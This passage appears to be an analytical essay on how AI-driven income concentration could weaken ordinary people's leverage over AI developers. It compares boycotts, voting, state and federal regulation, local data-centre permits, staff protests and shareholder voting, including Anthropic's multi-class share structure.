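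In the last study, Vieites and colleagues interviewed 380 people in Rio de Janeiro, some in the wealthy South Zone and others in Maré, a group of poor neighbourhoods. The odds of having boycotted a company in the past year were almost ten times as high in the South Zone, although the confidence interval runs from about two to 45. Maré residents felt less in control of their lives and were less likely to believe that consumption could change anything. These beliefs statistically accounted for part of the gap. But the researchers measured the beliefs and the boycotts at the same time, so the beliefs could partly result from never having seen a boycott work.

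If AI made ordinary people poorer and less confident that companies needed them, q could fall along with s. In the fourth row of the table, the revenue at risk is 56% lower than at the start. If the lower 80% also became a tenth less likely to take part, it would be 60% lower. The size of that drop in participation is a guess, but for q to offset the fall in s, people would have to boycott more as they became poorer, and the survey evidence suggests they would boycott less.

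### How many people have to take part

Richer households may also find it easier to act together, because a boycott needs fewer of them. Diermeier and Van Mieghem model how the required number of participants affects whether a boycott takes off. The company gives in once k customers are boycotting, and every concerned customer then gains 1, whether or not they took part. Anyone who boycotts loses c, for example by having to drive to a petrol station further away.

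Customers reconsider one at a time. Each looks at how many others are boycotting and usually chooses the option with the higher payoff at that moment. Someone who joins too early loses c and achieves nothing. The customer who brings the total to k gains 1 − c. Once k customers have joined, another adds nothing, but if one of those k leaves, the whole group loses the concession.

The long-run result depends on which state is harder to leave. To build a boycott from nothing, k − 1 people must each join at a loss of c before it pays for anyone, which adds up to (k − 1)c. To break up a boycott of exactly k people, one of them must make a mistake that costs 1 − c. The boycott is the more stable state if 1 − c is greater than (k − 1)c, which simplifies to:

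k × c < 1

If people almost always act in their own interest, a mass boycott emerges in the long run when this condition holds, and hardly anyone boycotts when it doesn't. With 50 customers, if each one's loss from joining equals a twentieth of the benefit, the condition holds when ten boycotters are enough (10 × 0.05 = 0.5) but not when 30 are needed (30 × 0.05 = 1.5).

To put $200 million at risk over the Pentagon contract, 833,000 people would have had to cancel $20-a-month plans for a year. If each of them valued the change in OpenAI's conduct at $1,000, switching would be worthwhile only if it cost each person less than an eighth of a cent. With $200-a-month plans, 83,000 people would be enough, and the limit would rise to 1.2 cents. Both limits are unrealistically low, so under this model rich individuals have little more reason to switch than poor ones. Very large customers have much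 more reason, since about 90 companies that each paid $2.2 million a year could put the same amount at risk, and a group that small could easily meet to coordinate.

Concentration also reduces the leverage of the lower 80%. If their average subscription payment fell from $20 to $10 a month, twice as many subscribers in this group would have to cancel to cause the same loss of revenue.

Real people don't follow their own interests so closely, and Diermeier and Van Mieghem show that some randomness makes boycotts easier to start. In one of their examples, there are 50 customers, the cost is half the benefit, and people choose fairly erratically. A boycott that needs 17 people is the most likely outcome, even though k × c is 8.5. If it needs just 20, boycotts are possible but rare and brief. If it needs 45, the model no longer predicts any lasting boycott. With 500,000 customers, a boycott is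 the most likely outcome only for a tiny range of thresholds and costs.

The model leaves out the satisfaction people get from boycotting, which may explain why so many joined QuitGPT even though their own cancellation made no measurable difference. Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, allows for people who join almost automatically because they care so much. If there are enough of these committed people, hesitant people follow. Otherwise, the boycott fades.

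Consumers with small budgets can also gain leverage by organising. Diermeier and Van Mieghem cite a 1914 study which found that 72% of the concluded boycotts sponsored by American unions around 1900 achieved their aim. Union members were rarely rich, but they already belonged to a group that could tell them what to stop buying. Businesses responded by getting courts and lawmakers to ban many of these boycotts.

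### The most committed boycotters may spend the least

Delacote describes a boycott as a war of attrition, won by whichever side can hold out longer. In every period, customers decide whether to keep doing without the product, and the company decides whether to keep losing sales. Customers who care more about the cause should last longer, but he points out that people with strong environmental views may consume less, so the company loses little when they leave.

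Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month gives up almost nothing by boycotting it. A programmer who uses it for six hours a day gives up a lot, and may also pay ten times as much. Heavy users therefore have the most money to withdraw and the strongest reason to stay, unless a rival's product is just as good. Cheap substitutes make boycotts easier in both models. LSE USApp's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about highly competitive industries, using a third model in which a company, an activist and a regulator respond to one another.

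Free users have even less to withdraw, since OpenAI earns less than $1 a year in advertising from each of them. If 10 million left, OpenAI would lose under $10 million a year, about what it would lose if 42,000 subscribers cancelled $20-a-month plans.

Delacote's main example, tropical timber, suggests what could happen to the lower 80% if their share became very small. Environmental groups in rich countries called for boycotts of uncertified wood, and buyers had good substitutes. But only about 20% of tropical timber was exported, so the campaign hardly reached most of the loggers' customers. The boycotters made up too little of the market to have much effect, however committed they were.

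OpenAI can also absorb losses for a long time. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn through $45 billion this year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At that rate, the money would last almost three years. If OpenAI lost another $360 million a year, the money would run out about eight days sooner.

### Whether richer boycotters would want the same things

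If boycott power shifts to richer people, everyone else benefits from it only when both groups want the same concessions. On some issues they probably do. A household earning $300,000 has as much reason as one earning $50,000 to object to mass surveillance or to a model that helps people make pathogens.

Richer and poorer consumers are more likely to disagree about jobs and profits. Suppose a developer sells an AI system that replaces call-centre staff, and its shares rise by 5%. A household with $400,000 in those shares gains $20,000, while a call-centre worker with no shares may lose a year's pay. The worker would want customers to boycott the developer, but the household benefits when the system sells. In Morning Consult's survey, 32% of boycotters had at least $50,000 in investments, compared with 26% of all adults, so boycotters already tend to have somewhat more to lose if share prices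 fall.

Political differences could also matter. Democrats made up 36% of boycotters and Republicans 34%, but the Republicans earned more, owned more property and invested more, while the Democrats were more likely to share their opinions on social media. QuitGPT began as a protest against donations to Trump, whom the typical Republican boycotter strongly supports. If spending became more concentrated among such Republicans, a campaign of this kind could have fewer paying customers among its supporters without losing attention, and could face a stronger buycott.

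Frequent boycotts by richer people might also make it harder for others to be heard. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts*, a 2017 opinion column from UT Austin News, argued that overusing boycotts takes power away from those least able to bring about political change. Its argument fits King's suggestion that each boycott gets less attention when companies face so many.

### Bad publicity doesn't have to follow spending

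A fall in s might leave D, the damage from bad publicity, almost unchanged. A 2011 boycott of cottage cheese in Israel is the clearest evidence that managers fear more than lost sales. Consumers organised it on Facebook after prices had risen steeply. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel estimate in *Consumers' activism* that demand at the start of the boycott would have been 30% higher without it. Prices fell at once and were still low six years later.

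Hendel and colleagues separated the fear of losing customers from other worries by looking at how strongly sales responded to prices. After the boycott, shoppers switched brands much more readily, which gave each company a reason to charge less. But prices were substantially below the level this alone would justify. The researchers conclude that the companies also feared a public backlash. A backlash could have led to regulation or another boycott, so some of this fear may still have been about money. But it went beyond the sales the companies were losing at the time.

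If D is large enough, households keep their leverage even as their spending shrinks. With the 40% profit margin used earlier, the revenue at risk from the lower 80% adds $112 million of pressure in the first row of the table and only $8 million in the last. If bad publicity cost the company $200 million, it would give up a practice worth $150 million in either case.

Bad publicity could cost a company that much through its investors. *Ideology-Driven Social Media Opinions and Market Responses to Polarizing Boycotts* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, found that share prices fell by an average of 1% in the seven trading days after a polarising boycott gained attention online, and by 2.3% over 60 days. A 2.3% fall in OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion would be almost $20 billion. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. On March 31, four weeks after the boycott's peak, it completed a funding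 round of $122 billion. Some investors may have agreed to terms before the boycott, but there is little sign that the boycott deterred them.

### What investors do to small losses

Measuring the losses in company value instead of revenue doesn't change their ratio, because the same multiple applies to both. At OpenAI's March valuation of about 35 times its annual run rate, a boycott that cut revenue by $360 million a year would reduce the company's value by about $13 billion. If the Pentagon paid $200 million every year, giving up its contract would reduce OpenAI's value by about $7 billion. The boycott would still cost OpenAI 1.8 times as much as giving up the contract.

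High valuations therefore help boycotters only if investors see the cancellations as a worse sign for future growth than the lost contract.

Investors have recently proved sensitive to slower growth. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal expectations. Several AI-related shares fell on the news, and OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly responsible, and competition from Anthropic and Google had increased.

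The shortfall came to about $12.5 billion a year, 35 times what OpenAI would have lost if 1.5 million people had cancelled. Investors could easily overlook a boycott by that many people when revenue is growing by billions of dollars a quarter. When revenue is flat, as it was this autumn, the same boycott would make it fall by 0.7%.

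## Votes, laws and local permits as substitutes

A household that loses half its income has much less spending to withhold from OpenAI, but it keeps all its votes. Elected officials can also order a developer to change course, while customers can only make it expensive to refuse. But money also buys political influence, and AI companies and their investors have plenty of money. If policy already follows the wishes of the rich, concentrated income would weaken ordinary people as voters too.

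### Whose wishes become policy

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans about a specific policy change. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and recorded whether the government adopted the change. He and Page then examined how well each group's support predicted adoption, controlling for the other groups' support and the positions of organised interest groups.

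Whether the government adopted a policy change depended heavily on support at the 90th income percentile and hardly at all on support in the middle. It adopted about 18% of changes when a fifth of affluent people were in favour, and about 45% when four-fifths were. Replying to critics on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page restated their finding that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

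Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 questions, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The affluent had more success in getting changes passed, with the government adopting 37% of the changes that only they favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

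Enns, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises Gilens's earlier work for examining only policies on which income groups differed. A reader's comment under Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, illustrates the problem with four invented policies. In this version, the government weighs both groups equally, so a policy's chance of adoption is the average of their support:

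| Policy | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, adoption clearly rises with support. A researcher who keeps only B and C sees poor people's support rise from 30% to 70% with no effect on adoption, and concludes that the government ignores them. The same reasoning would imply that it ignores the rich too.

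Gelman told Enns that rich people still seem to have more say, and Enns agreed that influence probably differs a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Someone at the 90th percentile might be a well-paid engineer, while the very top includes billionaires who fund campaigns. The surveys can't measure the difference in influence between them.

A vote therefore probably has more influence than Gilens and Page concluded. But middle-income people may get much of what they want only because richer people want it too, and AI could make the two groups disagree more often, for example over software that replaces staff and raises share prices. If they disagreed on 40% of policies instead of 10%, and middle-income people still won the same share of those disagreements, they would lose about four times as many decisions. However, researchers have found that middle-class influence over taxes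 and benefits stayed stable while market incomes became more unequal.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Very rich donors can spend as much as they like on American elections through super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited donations as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

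Most of the money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. To match what Andreessen and Horowitz gave, 2.5 million people would each have to give $20.

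The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one critic out of Congress without getting a friendlier candidate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

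In the general election, candidates backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money spent on losing candidates came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". AI groups also backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, though mostly with under $1 million each. Public First was on the winning side in a Colorado House race, where it had opposed the incumbent.

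These defeats don't prove that the money was useless. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and would probably have beaten some of these candidates whatever anyone spent. Donors can also gain influence without changing who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto committees give modest sums to near-certain winners to reward loyalty and improve the committees' own records. The largest committee, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

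Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. A representative who expects to win by 30 points doesn't need the advertisements but may still hesitate to antagonize the people who paid for them, and that influence can't be measured from vote totals.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but it may be too early to rely on that. The $79 million was less than 0.2% of OpenAI's annual run rate, so the industry could spend many times more in 2028. The midterms show that voters can defeat well-funded candidates when they care about an issue and know who is paying. Both conditions are harder to meet for a technical amendment to a bill than for a local data centre.

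### State laws and the European comparison

California and New York have passed laws specifically for frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

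*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers publish safety frameworks and put them into practice. The approach leaves many of the important choices to the company. A developer that promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test, but the law doesn't stop it from selling models for military surveillance if its framework allows such sales.

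The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Bad publicity from breaking the law could easily cost more than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce risks to society at large, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their previous year's worldwide revenue, whether or not any customers leave. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, the limit would be about $390 million, which is what the company would lose if 1.6 million people gave up $20-a-month plans for a year. The highest claim for the number of cancellations during the ChatGPT boycott was slightly lower than 1.6 million.

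A law's force still depends partly on consumer spending, because a company can escape some laws by leaving the market. Suppose obeying a European rule costs a developer $1 billion a year. If its European business earns $5 billion a year in profit, it will obey. If Europeans become poorer and that profit falls to $500 million, the developer may withdraw its products instead. A government has more power over a company whose staff, computers or headquarters are within its borders, which gives California and the US government options that most countries lack.

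### Federal bills and voluntary promises

Congress has not passed a comparable law. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good.

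By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

| Proposal | Main difference |
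|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That is much closer to the pause Gary Marcus wants than anything a household boycott could win. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and only one Republican backs it. Even after the Democratic victory, a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

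Federal policy currently relies partly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed a set of these, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

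A voluntary promise differs from a binding duty when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose an auditor recommends delaying a model, and each month of delay would cost the company $500 million. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, the government could refuse to approve the release. Under a voluntary accord, the company can release the model and accept the criticism. The accord does at least let anyone check whether each company has hired its auditor by January, but it could also make Congress less eager to pass a law.

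### How a boycott can lead to regulation

Governments sometimes wait in the hope that companies will reform themselves. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models this delay and how a boycott affects it. In the model, a company can reform at any time, a government can force it to, and campaigners can start or stop a boycott. The company and the government both prefer voluntary reform to regulation because regulation costs each of them more, though the company would most like not to reform at all. Campaigners gain the same from voluntary reform as from regulation.

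Suppose the reform is worth $10 million a year to the government and would cost it $2 million a year to enforce. Each year of waiting costs the government the $8 million net benefit of regulating. But if the company reforms itself, the government saves $2 million a year forever, which is worth $40 million today at an interest rate of 5%. The government is therefore just willing to wait if the company reforms at a rate of 8/40, or 0.2 a year. If the company were slower, the government would regulate at once. If it were faster, the government would always wait, and the company would no longer fear regulation.

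A boycott doesn't change that calculation, because the government in the model doesn't care about the boycott itself. The company therefore reforms at the same rate with or without one. Yet campaigners will bear the cost of a boycott only if it brings reform closer, so the chance of government action has to be higher while it lasts. Now suppose that reform would cost the company $4 million a year, or $5 million under regulation, and that boycotting costs campaigners a twentieth of what they would gain from reform. Egorov and Harstad's formulas then give these chances for a single year, each ignoring the possibility that the other happens first:

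| | Company reforms itself | Government regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Before a boycott | 18% | 6% |
| During a boycott | 18% | 20% |

If no government can regulate a company, a boycott works directly on the company and makes it more likely to reform while the boycott lasts. Two famous cases fit this pattern. Governments fully supported Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, so Greenpeace could win only by turning to consumers (Egorov and Harstad, 2018, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*). Campaigners boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over its marketing of infant formula, with little success until regulators intervened. India effectively banned Nestlé's promotions of formula and feeding bottles in 2003.

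In the formulas, the government's rate of action during a boycott doesn't depend on how much money the company loses. This is the most important part of the result for the lower 80%, because a boycott by people with little to spend could still bring regulation closer, even after it had become too small to worry the company.

The model doesn't include a mechanism by which the boycott influences the government. That influence is inferred on the grounds that nobody would boycott without it, but people also boycott to satisfy their consciences. The game has other possible outcomes, including one in which the company gives in immediately. In practice, boycotts probably influence the government through news coverage and voters, so a boycott that nobody notices is unlikely to produce a law.

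Egorov and Harstad also find that boycotts become rarer and shorter when the government is more active. If Congress passed one of the three bills and AI boycotts then faded, campaigners might have less reason to give up a product because a regulator could act. The decline wouldn't necessarily mean that the public had lost leverage.

### How residents stop a data centre

Residents have won much faster results by getting permits for data centres refused. A company that wants to build on farmland usually has to ask the county or town to rezone it, and an elected board votes after a public hearing. The local utility has to connect the site to the grid, state regulators may have to approve a new power line, and many sites need water and sewer services. A refusal at any of these stages can stop the project, whether or not the people refusing have ever paid for AI.

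Fortune (2026) describes crowded meetings of once-quiet boards in farming towns and suburbs, where residents press officials to reject the requests. Refusing water service can be just as effective. In April 2026 the utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped providing or approving water and sewer services for data centres for a year, according to Naked Capitalism's *How Local Communities Are Challenging Big Tech Data Centers’ Noise* (2026). The suspension blocked a centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, so the rule can also block projects unconnected to frontier developers.

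Secrecy makes it harder for residents to use local permits as leverage. Large cloud companies often have local governments sign nondisclosure agreements during early planning, according to *Datacenter Protests Center on How Facilities Are Built* (Jander, 2026). Residents may then hear of a project only after officials have spent months negotiating it. Microsoft has said it will stop using these agreements.

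In Prince William County, Virginia, developers set off a long fight when they proposed the Digital Gateway, a complex of up to 37 data centres on about 2,000 acres beside the Manassas battlefield. In December 2022 a county supervisor resigned after a recall campaign over his plan to sell his own land for the project. In June 2023 the board's chair lost her primary to an opponent of data centre expansion. The outgoing board still approved the rezoning in December 2023, by four votes to three, after a hearing of about 27 hours.

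Residents sued, and in August 2025, twenty months after the developers won the vote, a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't given the public proper notice of the hearing. The developers lost their permission to build and appealed. The county's mistake gave opponents another chance to stop the project after voting out the chair had failed to do so. According to a local campaigner quoted by Fortune (2025), candidates from both parties now treat opposition to data centres as a requirement for running.

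The number of such defeats has grown rapidly. The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, though some of these may only have been delayed. The Spectator counts more than 70 rejections or restrictions in the first four months, more than in all of 2025. The Spectator's count excludes projects that companies withdrew because of local opposition, so the two totals don't measure the same thing.

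In November, 41 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in ten states, and all but one went against the industry. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of them were in Ohio. Four Ohio towns banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned data centres outright. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Voters also put some of the measures on the ballot themselves, so the results overstate how hostile the average town is. But opposition extends beyond these places. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

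Delaying a project can cost a company as much as a large boycott would. The 75 projects averaged about $1.7 billion each. If a project that size would earn 15% a year, and the money earns 5% elsewhere during the delay, a one-year delay costs about $170 million. That is close to the value of OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract. However, the loss may fall on a property company or cloud provider instead of the AI developer, which is affected mainly when computing power is scarce.

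### When the project moves elsewhere

A company that loses in one town can apply in another. Suppose 80% of suitable towns would refuse a data centre, each decides independently, and the company can try ten. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company will usually find a site. If 95% would refuse, that chance rises to 60%. Local opposition therefore does little to reduce total construction unless almost every town would refuse, although each refusal protects the town that makes it and may push the company to a more expensive location.

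The count of blocked projects doesn't show how many companies later built elsewhere. If most did, the $130 billion measures inconvenience more than lost computing power. Companies can also build abroad.

State governments can block many projects at once. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on data centre projects of more than 50 megawatts. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, had called for a pause there until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the US Senate race in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, but that decision belongs to the state legislature. The exemption could cost Texas about $3.3 billion.

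Permits also cover only some of what the public might want. A board can require quieter fans or a new substation, but its zoning powers concern land use, so it would struggle to refuse a building because of what the AI inside will do. A town could win every demand about noise and water without affecting military contracts or mass layoffs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the focus on data centres hides the larger problem of AI companies' concentrated power and political influence.

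Votes, laws and local permits give residents leverage that doesn't depend on their spending, but this leverage could still weaken if AI made them poorer. Suppose a data centre offers a town of 10,000 people $20 million a year in taxes, or $2,000 per resident. Residents with secure jobs may decide that the money isn't worth the noise. If many have lost their wages and the town can no longer pay its teachers, the offer becomes much harder to refuse, and residents might use the votes they still have to let the company in.

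## Workers, investors, large customers and shared ownership as substitutes

AI developers need engineers, capital, large contracts and data. The people who supply these can threaten to withhold them, even if a town approves a data centre because it needs the tax revenue. Many of these suppliers can withhold far more than a household that cancels a $20 subscription, but ordinary households benefit only if the suppliers want the same things as they do.

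### Staff who threaten to leave

Staff at a frontier developer showed their power most clearly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, and investors also pressed the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

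The directors could have stood by their decision, but hardly any staff would have been left to run the company. No boycott has threatened a developer with so large a loss. But the staff used their leverage to defeat a board that was supposed to restrain the company on the public's behalf. Many employees also held equity and were waiting for a share sale that depended on OpenAI surviving.

Google's staff once won a concession closer to what outside critics wanted. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

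A similar campaign failed in 2026. On May 1 the Department of War named Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had tried to prevent the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and then it quietly signed.

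Turner left. A director who complained that management had lost its moral compass also left (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC found several others who had left or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). There is no sign that Google changed the contracts in response.

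Project Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first. By 2026, Google's rivals were signing similar agreements and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, so Google would have had much more to lose by giving in to staff. The objectors also left one at a time. Losing 20 engineers on the same day might stop a project, but managers can replace them if they resign in different months.

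Through a union, staff could make such threats collectively. On November 12, two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to let DeepMind staff vote on whether to have a union. About 1,000 people could vote, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Wired report. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200 and reports that the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith.

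British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays. Even if staff won the vote, they would have to persuade Google to discuss military work, perhaps by threatening to strike over pay.

### What happens when AI does the research

Staff have leverage because their skills are scarce, and developers are trying to make those skills less scarce. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in this.

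Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers threaten to walk out. If people do all the research, the developer would lose about 30% of its output. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, the developer would lose about 3%, and that loss would last only until AI takes over the rest.

The remaining human work could be a bottleneck, though. If AI ran every experiment but the company still relied on 20 people to decide which results to trust, 15 of them could halt nearly everything. For a time, automation might give a few senior researchers more leverage than the whole staff has now, while everyone else lost theirs. Those few would probably own a lot of shares, which would give them a reason to keep the company growing.

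Employees can also tell outsiders what they have seen, as the leaks about OpenAI's Pentagon deal showed. They don't need scarce skills to do this, but a company with 200 employees has fewer potential witnesses than one with 5,000 and can more easily guess who talked.

### Why voting shares can work better than selling them

Investors who object to a company's conduct can sell their shares or use them to vote. In a model by Broccardo and colleagues, selling puts little pressure on companies because it lowers the share price, which attracts investors who don't care about the conduct. If a tenth of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than a tenth of companies clean up. Boycotts have the same weakness, because they lower the product's price and attract other buyers. If people in the model have only the modest concern for others that people show in experiments, nobody sells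 or boycotts unless the harm is extreme.

Voting avoids this problem. Let B be the harm that a change of conduct would prevent, C its cost to the company, w the fraction of the company that a shareholder owns, and λ (lambda) the weight this shareholder puts on everyone's welfare, from 0 for none upwards. Shareholders in the model vote as if their own vote decides the result, so they support the change when:

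λ × (B − C) > w × C

Suppose a developer could prevent $15 billion of harm at a cost of $10 billion, for a net benefit to society of $5 billion. A shareholder with a λ of 0.01 values that benefit at $50 million. That shareholder would vote for the change if they owned a millionth of the company and stood to lose $10,000, but against it if they owned 1% and stood to lose $100 million. Small shareholders with varied investments therefore have the best incentives, and founders or managers with large holdings have poor ones.

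Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) prove in *Exit versus Voice* that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while selling and boycotting do so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, though neither approach generally produces the best outcome.

The result assumes that shareholders get to vote on the question, that no single holder has a majority, and that the cost falls on only one of the many companies they own. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, because spreading money across companies doesn't protect investors from a cost that all the companies share. Suppose replacing staff with AI raises profits everywhere and lifts the whole stock market by 3%. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies, would give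 up $15,000 by stopping the replacement.

Shareholder votes are also more concentrated than consumer spending. According to Federal Reserve figures for 2025, the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1%. The lower 80% account for at least two-fifths of consumer spending even on the Moody's estimate, but own at most an eighth of shares. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, this need not matter, because rich shareholders who care a little about other people would vote to spare them harm. But ordinary households would then depend on the goodwill of people who may profit from the harmful practice.

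### What Anthropic's public shareholders can decide

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how easily a company can remove the conditions for this result. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion for between 6% and 7% of the company. It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
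| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
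| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, and the co-founders can win it alone. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders could therefore vote to keep a contract even if every public shareholder voted to end it.

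Public shareholders could matter if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote, because the co-founders' share of the vote then follows the split among Class A holders. They could also matter once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, because the founders' share then lapses. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders would need several elections to replace the directors they choose, and the trust would still pick most of the board.

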